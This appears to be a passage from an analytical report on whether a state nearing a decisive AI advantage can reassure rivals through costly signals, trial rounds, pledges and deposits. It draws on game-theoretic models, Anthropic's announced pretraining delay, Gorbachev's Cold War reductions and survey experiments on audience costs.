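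Uncertainty does make the loss r matter. An aggressive A that waits and fails to gain the advantage faces the outcome it fears, a rival that may catch up. If that loss is r, A's limit becomes c + qV_D − (1 − q)r. With q = 0.2 and r = 20, the limit is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4, and a payment between 4 and 10 would separate the types. This aggressor thinks dominance is unlikely and parity nearly intolerable, so it would accept war now rather than pay much for more time. Such governments are possible, but B would have to be confident that it faced this kind of aggressor and not one willing to gamble on the breakthrough.

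The two types might also differ in how much they dread war. Let c_R be how bad war is for a restrained A, and c_A how bad it is for an aggressive A. A sunk cost can then separate the types only if c_R ≥ c_A + qV_D. If the advantage is certain and c_A is 10, a restrained government must consider war at least six times as bad as an aggressive one does. A leader with a secure bunker and little concern for the population might come close to being such an aggressor. But aggressive leaders also have cities, armies and positions to lose, and a nuclear war could destroy the state with which they hoped to dominate others.

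The requirement is less extreme when the advantage is unlikely. With q = 0.2, c_R need only be 20, twice the aggressor's 10. If c_R is 25, a restrained A would make a payment of 22 but an aggressive A would not. In the model, a government that values peace more, perhaps because its prosperity depends on trade with B, is equivalent to one that suffers more in war. But B would need good evidence of the difference, because an aggressive A also has a strong incentive to talk about the horrors of war and the benefits of trade.

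The remaining possibility is a signal whose cost depends on A's type, m_R for a restrained A and m_A for an aggressive A. If war is equally bad for both types and the advantage is certain, separation requires m_R ≤ c and m_A ≥ c + V_D, so the signal must cost the aggressive type at least V_D more. In the standard example, a signal that cost 5 for a restrained A would have to cost at least 60 for an aggressive A.

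Domestic politics can create a gap of this kind. A conciliatory gesture that pleases a moderate government's supporters may split a coalition of hawks. But domestic politics is unlikely to create a gap as large as 50, because a leader who foresees world dominance can offer disappointed supporters a generous share of it later.

Giving up offensive power is the more obvious way to make an aggressor lose a lot by sending a signal. Suppose A scraps forces that were worth 5 to it for defence, and that without them it could gain nothing by exploiting its advantage. An aggressive A loses the 5 and its expected gain of 50. It would still rather disarm and end up with −5 than fight and end up with −10. Both types therefore scrap the forces. B still doesn't know which type it faces, but no longer needs to, because neither would exploit the advantage.

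A signal of this sort protects B as well as informing it, because it changes what A can gain later. It would protect B even if B were sure that A was aggressive.

If only one type of government could send a signal, observers would not need to compare what each type gives up to send it. Sobel treats games with verifiable information as a separate class, in which each type has some signal that no other type can send. For example, a restrained government could safely open its files, but an aggressive one that kept written plans for subjugating its rival could not. It is hard to know that the files are complete, however, and a government that intends to decide later may not have written anything down.

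### Anthropic's delay in pretraining

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a sacrifice that a foreign government might have taken as a sign of restraint. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". No particular incident prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

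A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human intentions), security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost progress.

Amodei considered a six-week delay a substantial concession, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Postponing one training run does little if the company's other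 research continues.

By a rough calculation, a three-day delay would matter little to an aggressor. Suppose the United States leads by nine months, has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and loses that chance in proportion to the lead time it gives up. A three-day delay for the whole country would lower the chance to about 49.4 per cent, and an aggressive American government's expected gain would fall from 25 to 24.7. The actual delay applies to only one company, whose competitors did not have to stop.

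An aggressive government might even welcome the delay. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Better protection against theft makes it harder for a rival to catch up, and better alignment gives whoever controls a model a more dependable tool. A government that planned to exploit its advantage would want both. To that extent, an aggressive or a restrained government might choose the delay for its own benefit, so a rival should not treat all of it as a sacrifice made for reassurance.

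The financial cost is also hard to see. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that a widely followed share index was adding the company that day, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares, which may explain some of the rise. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing, but it is no sign that investors expected a large cost.

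Outsiders also could not easily check the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. An outside review of the company's pace of development was also hard to check. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but 凤凰网 reports that the company, citing commercial sensitivity, blacked out most of the evidence METR considered important.

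A less prominent promise in Amodei's essay might slow development more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if a developer followed such a rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group to calculate that the rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). That is much shorter than the American lead over China, and research continues during each wait with the best model already in use. The signal consists of a separate delay for each new model, and Anthropic can cancel future delays. It also decides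 which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

Amodei's essay gives a foreign government other reasons for caution. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says that the essay also called for tighter limits on exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the essay as arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The argument that American companies can be careful because their rivals will remain behind would do little to reassure a Chinese official who feared a decisive American advantage.

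In a September essay, Amodei had already called for both a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The 凤凰网 report on the November delay described Anthropic as putting the brakes on AI and did not mention the export controls. The Chinese public may therefore get a more reassuring picture than the officials who read the original.

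The delay is hard to read as a sign of American restraint mainly because Anthropic is not the American state. Even if it promises to train a model later, it cannot promise how a president will use the finished model. In September, President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A foreign government that treats AI companies as arms of the state would have to reconcile his statement with Anthropic's, and it could reasonably give his more weight because he commands the armed forces.

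The delay suggests that Anthropic's leaders will accept at least some inconvenience for the sake of safety, and that the US government was not forcing them to train at full speed. But a developer's caution about accidents and misuse is not evidence of how a state would treat its rivals.

Lifland proposes a stronger step, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiations on an international slowdown. If the US government ordered the pause, the signal would at least come from the actor whose intentions China fears. A pause long enough to eliminate the American lead would also deprive an aggressive government of most of its expected gain, whereas a delay of a few days would not.

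## Building trust in small steps when the largest stake comes last

An advance payment cannot show restraint, because an aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. Passing up a chance to take advantage of a rival might avoid this problem, because only an aggressor wants that advantage, so an aggressor posing as restrained would sacrifice more. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) builds a theory on this difference and concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

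Kydd's model is about the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, so that two states with no real quarrel may become enemies. It is the best-known argument against the "offensive realist" view that this dilemma is a permanent feature of world politics. Offensive realists hold that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and must assume the worst.

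### A trial round before the main one

Two states meet twice, and each time both decide at once whether to cooperate or defect. The second meeting is usually the more important. Kydd's illustration is a trade treaty followed by a security treaty. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give these payoffs for the second round:

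| Outcome | If the state is restrained | If it is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Being cheated hurts both types equally, but only an aggressive state prefers cheating to mutual cooperation. Let trust, t, be the probability each state assigns to the other being restrained. If the two met only once, a restrained state would expect 3t − 1 from cooperating with a partner that cooperates only if restrained, and t from defecting. It would therefore cooperate only if t were at least one half. Below that level, two restrained states would both defect and get 0 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating.

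The trial round can prevent this. Its payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, the size of the first stake relative to the second. Suppose that restrained states cooperate in the trial and aggressive ones defect, and that restrained states cooperate again only if both did so the first time. With t = 0.25, a state can expect these totals over the two rounds:

| First stake, α | Restrained, cooperates first | Restrained, defects first | Aggressive, cooperates first | Aggressive, defects first |
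|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

When the first stake is 0.2, an aggressive state does better by cooperating, because it can then cheat a trusting partner when more is at stake, so cooperation in the trial is weak evidence of restraint. When the first stake is 2, even a restrained state won't risk cooperating. At 0.75, restrained states prefer to cooperate and aggressive ones prefer to cheat immediately, so the trial shows which type each state is.

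The same comparisons give the limits on α, the ratio of the first stake to the second. A restrained state cooperates in the first stage if α(3t − 1) + 2t is at least αt. When t is below one half, this means α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). An aggressive state defects in the first stage if 2αt is at least α(2t − 1) + 2t, which means α ≥ 2t. With t = 0.25, the first stake must therefore be between 0.5 and 1 times the second.

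These limits match the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When trust is one third, for example, the formulas give a range from 0.67 to 2. Yoder and Haynes predict separation at stakes of 0.8 and 1, imitation by some aggressive players at 0.6 and below, and general defection at 2, where a restrained player is indifferent.

When t is between zero and one half, 2t is smaller than 2t/(1 − 2t), so a suitable first stake exists however little the two states trust each other. Kydd took this to mean that genuine security seekers can always find signals to reassure each other. In another paper, *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), Kydd found that small initial gestures can also build trust in groups of more than two.

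### When the second stake is a decisive advantage

The range of suitable stakes narrows as trust falls. It runs from 0.2 to 0.25 when t is 0.1, and from 0.1 to 0.111 when t is 0.05. In the second case, two suspicious governments would have to agree on the value of a trial to within about 10%, though they can hardly put a number on either stake.

Raising the stakes of the second round does not narrow the range if every payoff grows in proportion, because α is a ratio. But the first stake then has to grow as well. A trade treaty that was a good test before an arms agreement may put far too little at risk to test a state before it gains a decisive advantage. At t = 0.25, the first round would have to put at least half as much at risk as the final round.

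The range does narrow if the final round becomes more attractive to an aggressor without becoming more valuable to a restrained state. If an aggressive state gains G instead of 2 from cheating in the second round, and every other payoff stays the same, the lower limit rises to tG while the upper limit stays at 2t/(1 − 2t). With t = 0.25, the range is 0.75 to 1 when G is 3. It disappears when G exceeds 4, because any trial tempting enough to expose an aggressor is then too dangerous for a restrained state.

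A decisive advantage is probably this kind of prize, because in the standard example an aggressive A gains six times as much as a restrained A when B waits.

In Kydd's game, both states also have hidden intentions and either can cheat the other, which may not be true of the AI problem. Low trust makes small trials informative in his game because an aggressive state that expects to meet another aggressor has little hope of finding a victim in the second round. In the AI case, however, if B waits, State A will be able to exploit its advantage whatever B is like, so B's bad reputation doesn't reduce A's temptation.

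In a one-sided version of the trial, A has a chance to take something from B before A gains its advantage. The prize is worth v to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and B will attack if A takes it. A restrained A passes up the chance and loses nothing. An aggressive A gets v − 10 by taking the prize and 50 by waiting, so it reveals itself only if v is at least 60. To expose an aggressive A, the trial would have to offer it more than the decisive advantage would, and a B that could lose that much would already be at A's mercy.

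Adding more steps doesn't help, because an aggressor that grabs any one prize exposes itself and loses its chance at the rest. It therefore compares each prize with the largest one still to come, so ten tests worth 6 each reveal no more than one. Uncertainty about whether A will gain the AI advantage helps. If the probability is q, v need only be 10 + 50q, or 15 when q is 0.1. Such tests are therefore most useful early, while a decisive advantage still looks unlikely.

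### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-sided game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. Over 18 sessions, a computer repeatedly paired participants at random. Each participant learned their own type and the chance that their partner was restrained, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first stake took six values between 0.2 and 2. The second round paid up to $1. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and said how confident they were.

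The researchers deliberately chose conditions that favoured the theory. It predicted that restrained players would cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 conditions, and that pairs of restrained players would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of them.

The stakes affected behaviour in the direction that Kydd's model predicts. Both types cooperated less in the first round as its stakes rose, but aggressive players gave up on cooperation sooner. Restrained players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when α was 0.2 and nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. Participants also trusted signals more when the stakes were higher, and pairs of restrained players were most successful when the stakes were intermediate.

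Cooperation was much less common than predicted. Taking all levels of trust together, the share of restrained pairs that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 per cent, when α was 0.6. Even with trust of two thirds, the best rate was 54 per cent. With trust of one third, restrained pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at intermediate stakes, although the theory predicts full success at some of those stakes. Initial trust mattered far more than Kydd had suggested, although the model does predict that a narrower range of stakes will work when trust is low.

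Excessive pessimism seems to explain some of this. Restrained players defected 43.4 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperating first was the better choice, given how others behaved. For example, with trust of two thirds and α at 0.6, cooperating first was worth $0.91 on average and defecting first $0.65. When their partner cooperated, restrained players who had defected in such conditions raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for those who had cooperated. They also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent.

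Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do, but may describe how some people think. Government officials might reason better than students, which would bring real states closer to the predictions. But the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, and could lose only a little money by trusting the wrong person.

The shortfall matters more as the final stake grows. When signals are imperfect, a state has to consider the damage a cheat could do in the second round. That damage would be irrelevant if a trial separated the types perfectly, because the state could then trust its partner completely. A restrained player in the experiment needed only to think its partner as likely as not to cooperate before risking cooperation in the second round, whereas State B in the standard example needs to be 90 per cent sure of A. Nearly 85 per cent of the signals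 sent at the highest stakes in the laboratory were honest, which would still not be enough for State B.

Weak signals can still prevent some conflicts. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) modelled two groups that meet over many generations and remember their last encounter only imprecisely. After an alarming encounter, members of a peaceful group sometimes make a sacrifice to send a private reassurance. This works only if the sacrifice is moderate, since hostile groups imitate a signal that requires too little and nobody sends one that requires too much. Even then, hostile groups imitate the signal often enough that the receiver is barely willing to trust it. The signal makes conflicts between peaceful groups less likely to start but doesn't shorten those that do.

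The same model gives a reason to begin in private. If the reassurance may leak, later generations can settle into permanent peace after a success becomes public, or into permanent distrust after a failure does. Hostile groups in this model always fight and have no special prize to wait for, so the model is more favorable to costly signals than B's situation is.

### Gorbachev's reductions

The main historical case for gradual reassurance is the end of the Cold War. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd's 2005 book, treats the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as the first important costly signal from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. Gorbachev then took larger steps. In 1988 he began withdrawing Soviet forces from Afghanistan, and that December he told the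 United Nations that he would unilaterally cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Kydd argues that these steps persuaded even suspicious observers because an expansionist leader would not have taken them.

As in the model, the stakes rose over time, but American opinion had begun to shift before most of the military concessions. Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 to 80,000 between 1986 and 1988. American officials took these changes seriously. In Moscow in May 1988, six months before the troop cuts, President Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

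Such domestic reforms avoid one of the difficulties in Kydd's game. A government that frees dissidents doesn't expose itself to foreign attack, so it can make a dramatic gesture even when trust is very low. Their weakness is that domestic policy is only loosely connected to foreign policy, so a government can treat its own citizens well and still want to dominate other countries.

The military steps reduced the Soviet threat as well as providing evidence of Soviet intentions. The missile treaty by itself changed the balance only modestly, since the Soviet Union kept thousands of other warheads that could reach the same targets. The 1988 announcement went further by including the withdrawal of six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to force river crossings. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have relied on these forces, so withdrawing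 them made Western governments safer even if they had misjudged Gorbachev.

They also became safer in case someone else replaced Gorbachev. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power. If they had succeeded, evidence about Gorbachev's character would have been worth little, but Soviet troops had already left Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and a new government could not have sent them back quickly or quietly. The episode is at least as strong a case for signals that also limit what the sender can do as for signals that only reveal intentions.

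Gorbachev's motives were mixed too. He badly wanted to spend less on defence, and a hostile but exhausted state might also have cut its forces to gain time. Letting Eastern Europe go is harder to explain as a way to gain time, because a recovering Soviet Union would have needed the positions it gave up there.

The biggest difference between the Soviet case and the AI problem is that the Soviet Union was in decline, so each year made it less able to benefit from a deception. A state approaching a decisive AI advantage becomes more able to benefit from one as time passes.

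### Why rising states are hard to read

Yoder argues that shifts in power are one of the main reasons reassurance is harder than showing resolve. Besides fearing punishment today, an aggressive rising state has to worry that early aggression could provoke its rivals into stopping its rise. The better its prospects, the more it gains by waiting. Even the strongest state in the world can be rising in this sense, if AI is about to free it from the limits its rivals still impose.

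Yoder's main example is China, which mostly cooperated with US-led institutions in the early 2000s. American observers couldn't tell whether this reflected its aims, since even a China that wanted to overturn the existing order would have cooperated to avoid containment and keep growing. The United States responded by hedging, which combined cooperation with military competition but stopped well short of preventive war. China has since pressed its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea more openly. That doesn't prove the earlier cooperation was a pretence, because its leaders and their aims may have changed along with its power.

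Growth can also change which goals a state pursues. A weak state has to concentrate on a few, so its good behaviour on other matters may mean only that it has not yet turned to them. Early hostility can mislead too. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to the United States than to Britain. Once the United States had grown powerful enough to settle these in its favour, the two countries found that they agreed on most broader questions. A state with powerful AI could pursue many more goals at once, and its past record would be little guide to how it would pursue those that had previously been beyond its means.

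Honest states may also behave in ways that look suspicious. A rising state that likes the current international order may still do little to support it, because a stronger power already upholds it. Britain had to judge whether a protectionist United States would one day support open trade, but could learn little about this from American policy at the time.

Models of reassurance give some reasons to doubt this pessimism. One, which Yoder calls a consistent finding, is that the greediest states do not wait. A state that wants something badly enough would rather take what it can now than hide its aims for years, even if others then oppose it. A state's patience is therefore some evidence, though weak, that its aims are moderate.

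In the standard example, suppose B starts with a 0.8 probability that A is restrained, and half of all aggressive governments would have grabbed something by now. A's good record raises B's estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, just short of the 0.9 B needs. If only one aggressive government in five would have acted by now, the estimate would rise to only 0.83. The closer a decisive advantage appears to be, the fewer aggressive governments will find it worth acting early, and B has good reason to be most afraid of the patient ones that remain hidden.

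B can also make waiting less attractive. In a model that Yoder published in 2019, a declining state withdraws from a region, which removes some constraints on the rising state and lets the declining state see how it then behaves. In another model, the declining state applies limited containment regardless of how the rising state behaves. An aggressor then gains less by pretending to be peaceful, because it faces some opposition anyway.

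Suppose that A has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which an aggressive A would value at 50, and that B would answer any land grab with sanctions and sabotage that cut the chance to 30 per cent. An aggressive A would lose 0.2 × 50 = 10 in expected value by exposing itself, so it would seize a poorly guarded territory only if that were worth more than 10. If B already contained A enough to hold its chance at 40 per cent, an aggressive A would lose only 5 by exposing itself, and would seize a territory worth 6. B would learn more about A from whether it seized the territory, but would risk losing it.

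Such a test can also mislead B. A restrained state might accept the offer too, and so look aggressive, since passing up territory or influence may weaken it against other enemies. The test also works only if B has a response milder than war that still affects A's prospects. Once A is so close to a decisive advantage that only an attack could stop it, an aggressor loses 60 if exposed, and B has nothing to offer that would tempt it.

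The formal results are mixed. Yoder and Haynes cite several models, including their own joint 2020 model, as showing that reassurance is still possible in theory while power is shifting. Yoder reports that signals in such models carry enough information to prevent full preventive war between states with compatible aims. But when the shift in power is large, the signals often cannot fully distinguish these states from those with incompatible aims, and some costly conflict short of war remains. A rapid AI breakthrough would also leave B little time to run tests and learn from them.

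## Commitments that make exploiting the advantage costly

Sunk costs and trial rounds are both meant to reveal what kind of government state A has. A large enough penalty for exploitation can keep the peace without revealing this, because it gives even an aggressive A a reason to hold back. Patell and Guest model two such penalties, one based on tied-hands costs and the other on reducible costs.

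### A penalty for breaking a promise

In the tied-hands game, A begins by making a pledge that carries a penalty of size m. B then attacks or waits, and if B waits, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back. Only exploitation triggers the penalty:

| Outcome | A, if restrained | A, if aggressive | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B waits, A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
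| B waits, A exploits | −m | 50 − m | −100 |

At the last step, an aggressive A gets 50 − m if it exploits its advantage and 0 if it holds back, so it holds back if m is at least 50, or in general if m ≥ V_D. B can work this out, so it waits. If A refused to make the pledge, B would attack and A would lose 10, so both types of A make it. This is a pooling equilibrium, and B learns nothing about A's type from the pledge.

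With a penalty of 50, B can safely wait even if it is certain that A is aggressive, whereas after a sunk cost it must still be 90 per cent sure that A is restrained. When B is certain that A is aggressive and is right, no signal of intentions could prevent war, because B already judges A's intentions correctly. The penalty prevents war by removing the incentive to exploit that made A's promise worthless, and both sides end up with 0 instead of −10. An aggressive government that expects an attack therefore gains 10 by binding itself, as much as a restrained one does. The penalty also binds later governments, as long as they would gain no more than 50 from exploitation.

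A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of at most 10 to avoid a war, but it can accept a tied-hands penalty of 50 or 500 because it does not expect to incur it. The main limit is the risk that A is penalised by mistake after keeping its word. If that risk were 5 per cent, A's expected loss would be 2.5 with a penalty of 50 and 25 with a penalty of 500, and the latter is worse than war.

A refusal to make the pledge is also easier to interpret than a refusal to sink costs. A restrained A loses nothing by making the pledge, so it has no reason to refuse. An aggressive A would gain 50 by refusing if B waited anyway, and would take the risk if it thought the chance of that was more than one in six. Under condition D1, which attributes an unexpected act to the type with most to gain from it, B should treat a refusal as a sign of aggression. For sunk costs, a refusal suggested restraint under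 the same test, because a restrained A had more reason to skip a customary payment.

In this model, a penalty that is too small does no good. If m is 40, an aggressive A still gains 10 by exploiting its advantage, and B again has to be 90 per cent sure of A's restraint. A penalty that might not be imposed has to be larger. If an aggressive A thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will impose it, m has to be 100.

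### When a pledge reveals the type

Patell and Guest prove that the two types cannot separate in the basic tied-hands game. Separation would require an aggressive A to refuse the pledge and accept a war in which it loses 10, but it can always do better by making the pledge and keeping it, for a payoff of 0.

The result changes if an aggressive A suffers a loss r from leaving its advantage unused, because B might later build powerful AI of its own. After making the pledge, it then gets 50 − m by exploiting its advantage and −r by holding back. It prefers to refuse and fight only if both of these are at least as bad as war. That requires r ≥ c, which is 10 in the standard example, and m ≥ V_D + c, which is 60. The table shows what an aggressive A would do if r were 12:

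| Penalty m | Pledges and exploits | Pledges and holds back | Refuses, and B attacks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −5 | −12 | −10 | Make the pledge and break it |
| 70 | −20 | −12 | −10 | Refuse the pledge |

A penalty of 55 would have restrained an aggressor that did not fear being overtaken, but this one does, so it breaks the pledge and accepts the penalty. At a penalty of 70 it refuses to pledge, so B can tell the types apart. The pledge then prevents a war with a restrained A, while an aggressive A reveals itself by refusing and fights. If r is below 10, the types don't separate, and the fear of being overtaken only raises the penalty needed for peace from V_D to V_D + r. If r is 5, for example, the penalty has to be 55.

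Few governments seem likely to meet the first condition. A government would have to think that living beside a rival that might catch up was at least as bad as being attacked now, and a war with a nuclear-armed rival could destroy it. The condition also fits poorly with the definition of a decisive advantage as one its holder can keep, because a state that can stay ahead indefinitely has little to fear from leaving its power unused.

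Separation is more plausible if A's lead may be temporary and the attack would be mild. Suppose B planned only to sabotage a training run, causing A a loss of 2. An aggressive A with r = 5 would then rather suffer the sabotage than accept a penalty of more than 52.

### A deposit instead of a pledge

In the reducible-cost game, A hands over a deposit of size m before B decides what to do. A recovers the whole deposit if it holds back and loses it if it exploits its advantage. At the last step, an aggressive A therefore has the same payoffs as after a pledge, 50 − m from exploiting its advantage and 0 from holding back, so it again holds back if m is at least 50. The conditions for separation are also the same as with a pledge.

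The two games differ if B attacks. A pledge leaves A's payoff from the war at −10, but Patell and Guest assume that A also loses any deposit it has made, so an A that has deposited 50 ends up with −60.

Suppose B is certain to attack unless A does something to reassure it. A deposit of 50 is then worth making only if it reduces the chance of an attack to less than one in six. If the chance without a deposit is 30 per cent, the deposit has to bring it below 5 per cent. In the model B always understands the deposit and waits, but a real government would have to allow for hawks on the other side who dismissed it as a trick.

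A could ask for terms that returned the deposit if B struck first. A's payoffs would then match those of the pledge, but somebody would have to decide, perhaps during the war, who had started it. A would also lose the use of its assets while they were on deposit. If that cost A 4 per cent of a deposit of 50 each year, the total loss after five years would equal the cost of a war.

A deposit does not depend on voters or foreign governments being willing and able to punish A when A is strongest. Patell and Guest consider deposits among the more promising costly signals for this reason, although governments have little experience with anything like them. The larger the penalty these audiences would impose without a deposit, the less A needs one.

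### Whether voters would punish a broken promise

In the standard example, the penalty has to be five times as bad for A as a war. Public disapproval seems far too weak to impose such a penalty, but audience costs fall on leaders, who may compare them with their own share of the gains rather than the country's. A president who expected to lose office for it might forgo a conquest that would enrich the nation. This works only if voters would object to the conquest and the president could not use the new power to stay in office.

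Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, describes the evidence on domestic audiences as mixed. A survey experiment by Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), *Backing Out or Backing In?*, found that Americans disapproved of a president breaking a promise to stay out of a foreign conflict. Quek (2017) used a similar design and also found that people punished a leader for violating a commitment to peace.

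In July and August 2021, Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues. They report in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) that people still penalised a leader who backed down from a threat, but gave as much support to a leader who entered a war after promising to stay out as to one who had been consistent. Yoder treats this as a failure to replicate both earlier findings, although Takei and Paolino repeated only one of the two experiments. Yoder also cites work that found weaker audience costs for broken assurances than for empty threats.

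Even the positive results come from cases where voters had something to lose. A president who breaks a promise to stay out of a war may get soldiers killed, whereas one who exploited a decisive advantage would be breaking a promise to a foreign adversary at little risk, and many voters might see the result as a triumph. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish the president for this. Yoder adds that publics tend to value a national reputation for resolve and are more likely to punish leaders for making concessions than for showing strength.

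Another difficulty is that a promise about powerful AI might have to last for many years, whereas a leader who makes a threat in a crisis usually has to carry it out or retreat within weeks. Fearon thought hand-tying worked less well for long-term policy, because leaders and circumstances change and a commitment attaches less directly to the person who made it. Yoder points out that the experiments with positive results simulated acute crises, so they provide little evidence about long-term promises.

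Leaders could try to create a more demanding audience. Yoder discusses Kydd's suggestion that a leader might publicly embrace a pacifist ideology, so that supporters would feel betrayed by any aggression. But supporters would not distinguish neatly between B and other states. A government bound in this way might find it hard to confront a hostile third state, so even a government that was honest about its peaceful intentions would give up some security.

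### Whether foreign governments would punish it

Other states can also penalise A by refusing to believe its later promises or to cooperate with it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested how power and past conduct affect trust in a state's assurances. In March 2018 they surveyed 1,028 Americans, a sample designed to be nationally representative. Participants read about a crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Japanese-administered Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened to act if it refused.

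Cebul and colleagues randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether China had kept a five-year-old agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then judged how likely China was to challenge the American military presence even if China got what it wanted. The researchers used the answers to measure confidence in China's assurance on a five-point scale, apparently from 0 to 4.

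- Chinese military superiority lowered confidence in the assurance by 0.18 points and raised the credibility of the threat by 0.40.
- A record of keeping the agreement raised confidence in the assurance by 0.34 points, from 1.72 to 2.06, and had no detectable effect on the credibility of the threat.
- Participants were about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand if China had kept its earlier agreement.

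The experiment supports the idea that greater power makes promises of restraint harder to believe, and that a good record can partly offset this. Cebul and colleagues found no sign that the record mattered less when China was stronger. But the stronger China in their scenario had only regional superiority over a nuclear-armed rival, far short of a decisive advantage. A good record also moved the average answer only from slightly below the middle of the scale to slightly above it, whereas B in the standard example has to be 90 per cent sure.

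A good record may show that a state has limited aims, or it may be an asset that the state is afraid to lose. The experiment does not separate these two effects. Only the fear of loss acts as a tied-hands penalty. Evidence of limited aims is only evidence about the state's type, and a state that is about to become dominant has a strong incentive to build a good record first.

Takei tried to isolate the effect of breaking a promise. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, the scenario in which China broke its word also had it behaving more aggressively, so participants might have been reacting to the aggression. Takei surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024 and told them about a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half read that China had announced it, and half read that Japan had. Within each group, some participants also learned that the build-up departed from the country's earlier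 commitment to peace. Participants then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's score by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The same act therefore lowered a rival's score among Americans more than twice as much as an ally's.

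The penalty was much weaker on other measures. Takei also asked whether participants supported the policy change, wanted to work with the government, and trusted it and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and none showed that China suffered more than Japan. People who no longer believed a government were still willing to cooperate with it on matters of common concern. Patell and Guest cite this experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. The experiment shows that breaking a promise makes people less likely to believe later ones, but Takei leaves open whether the prospect of that loss makes the original promise more credible.

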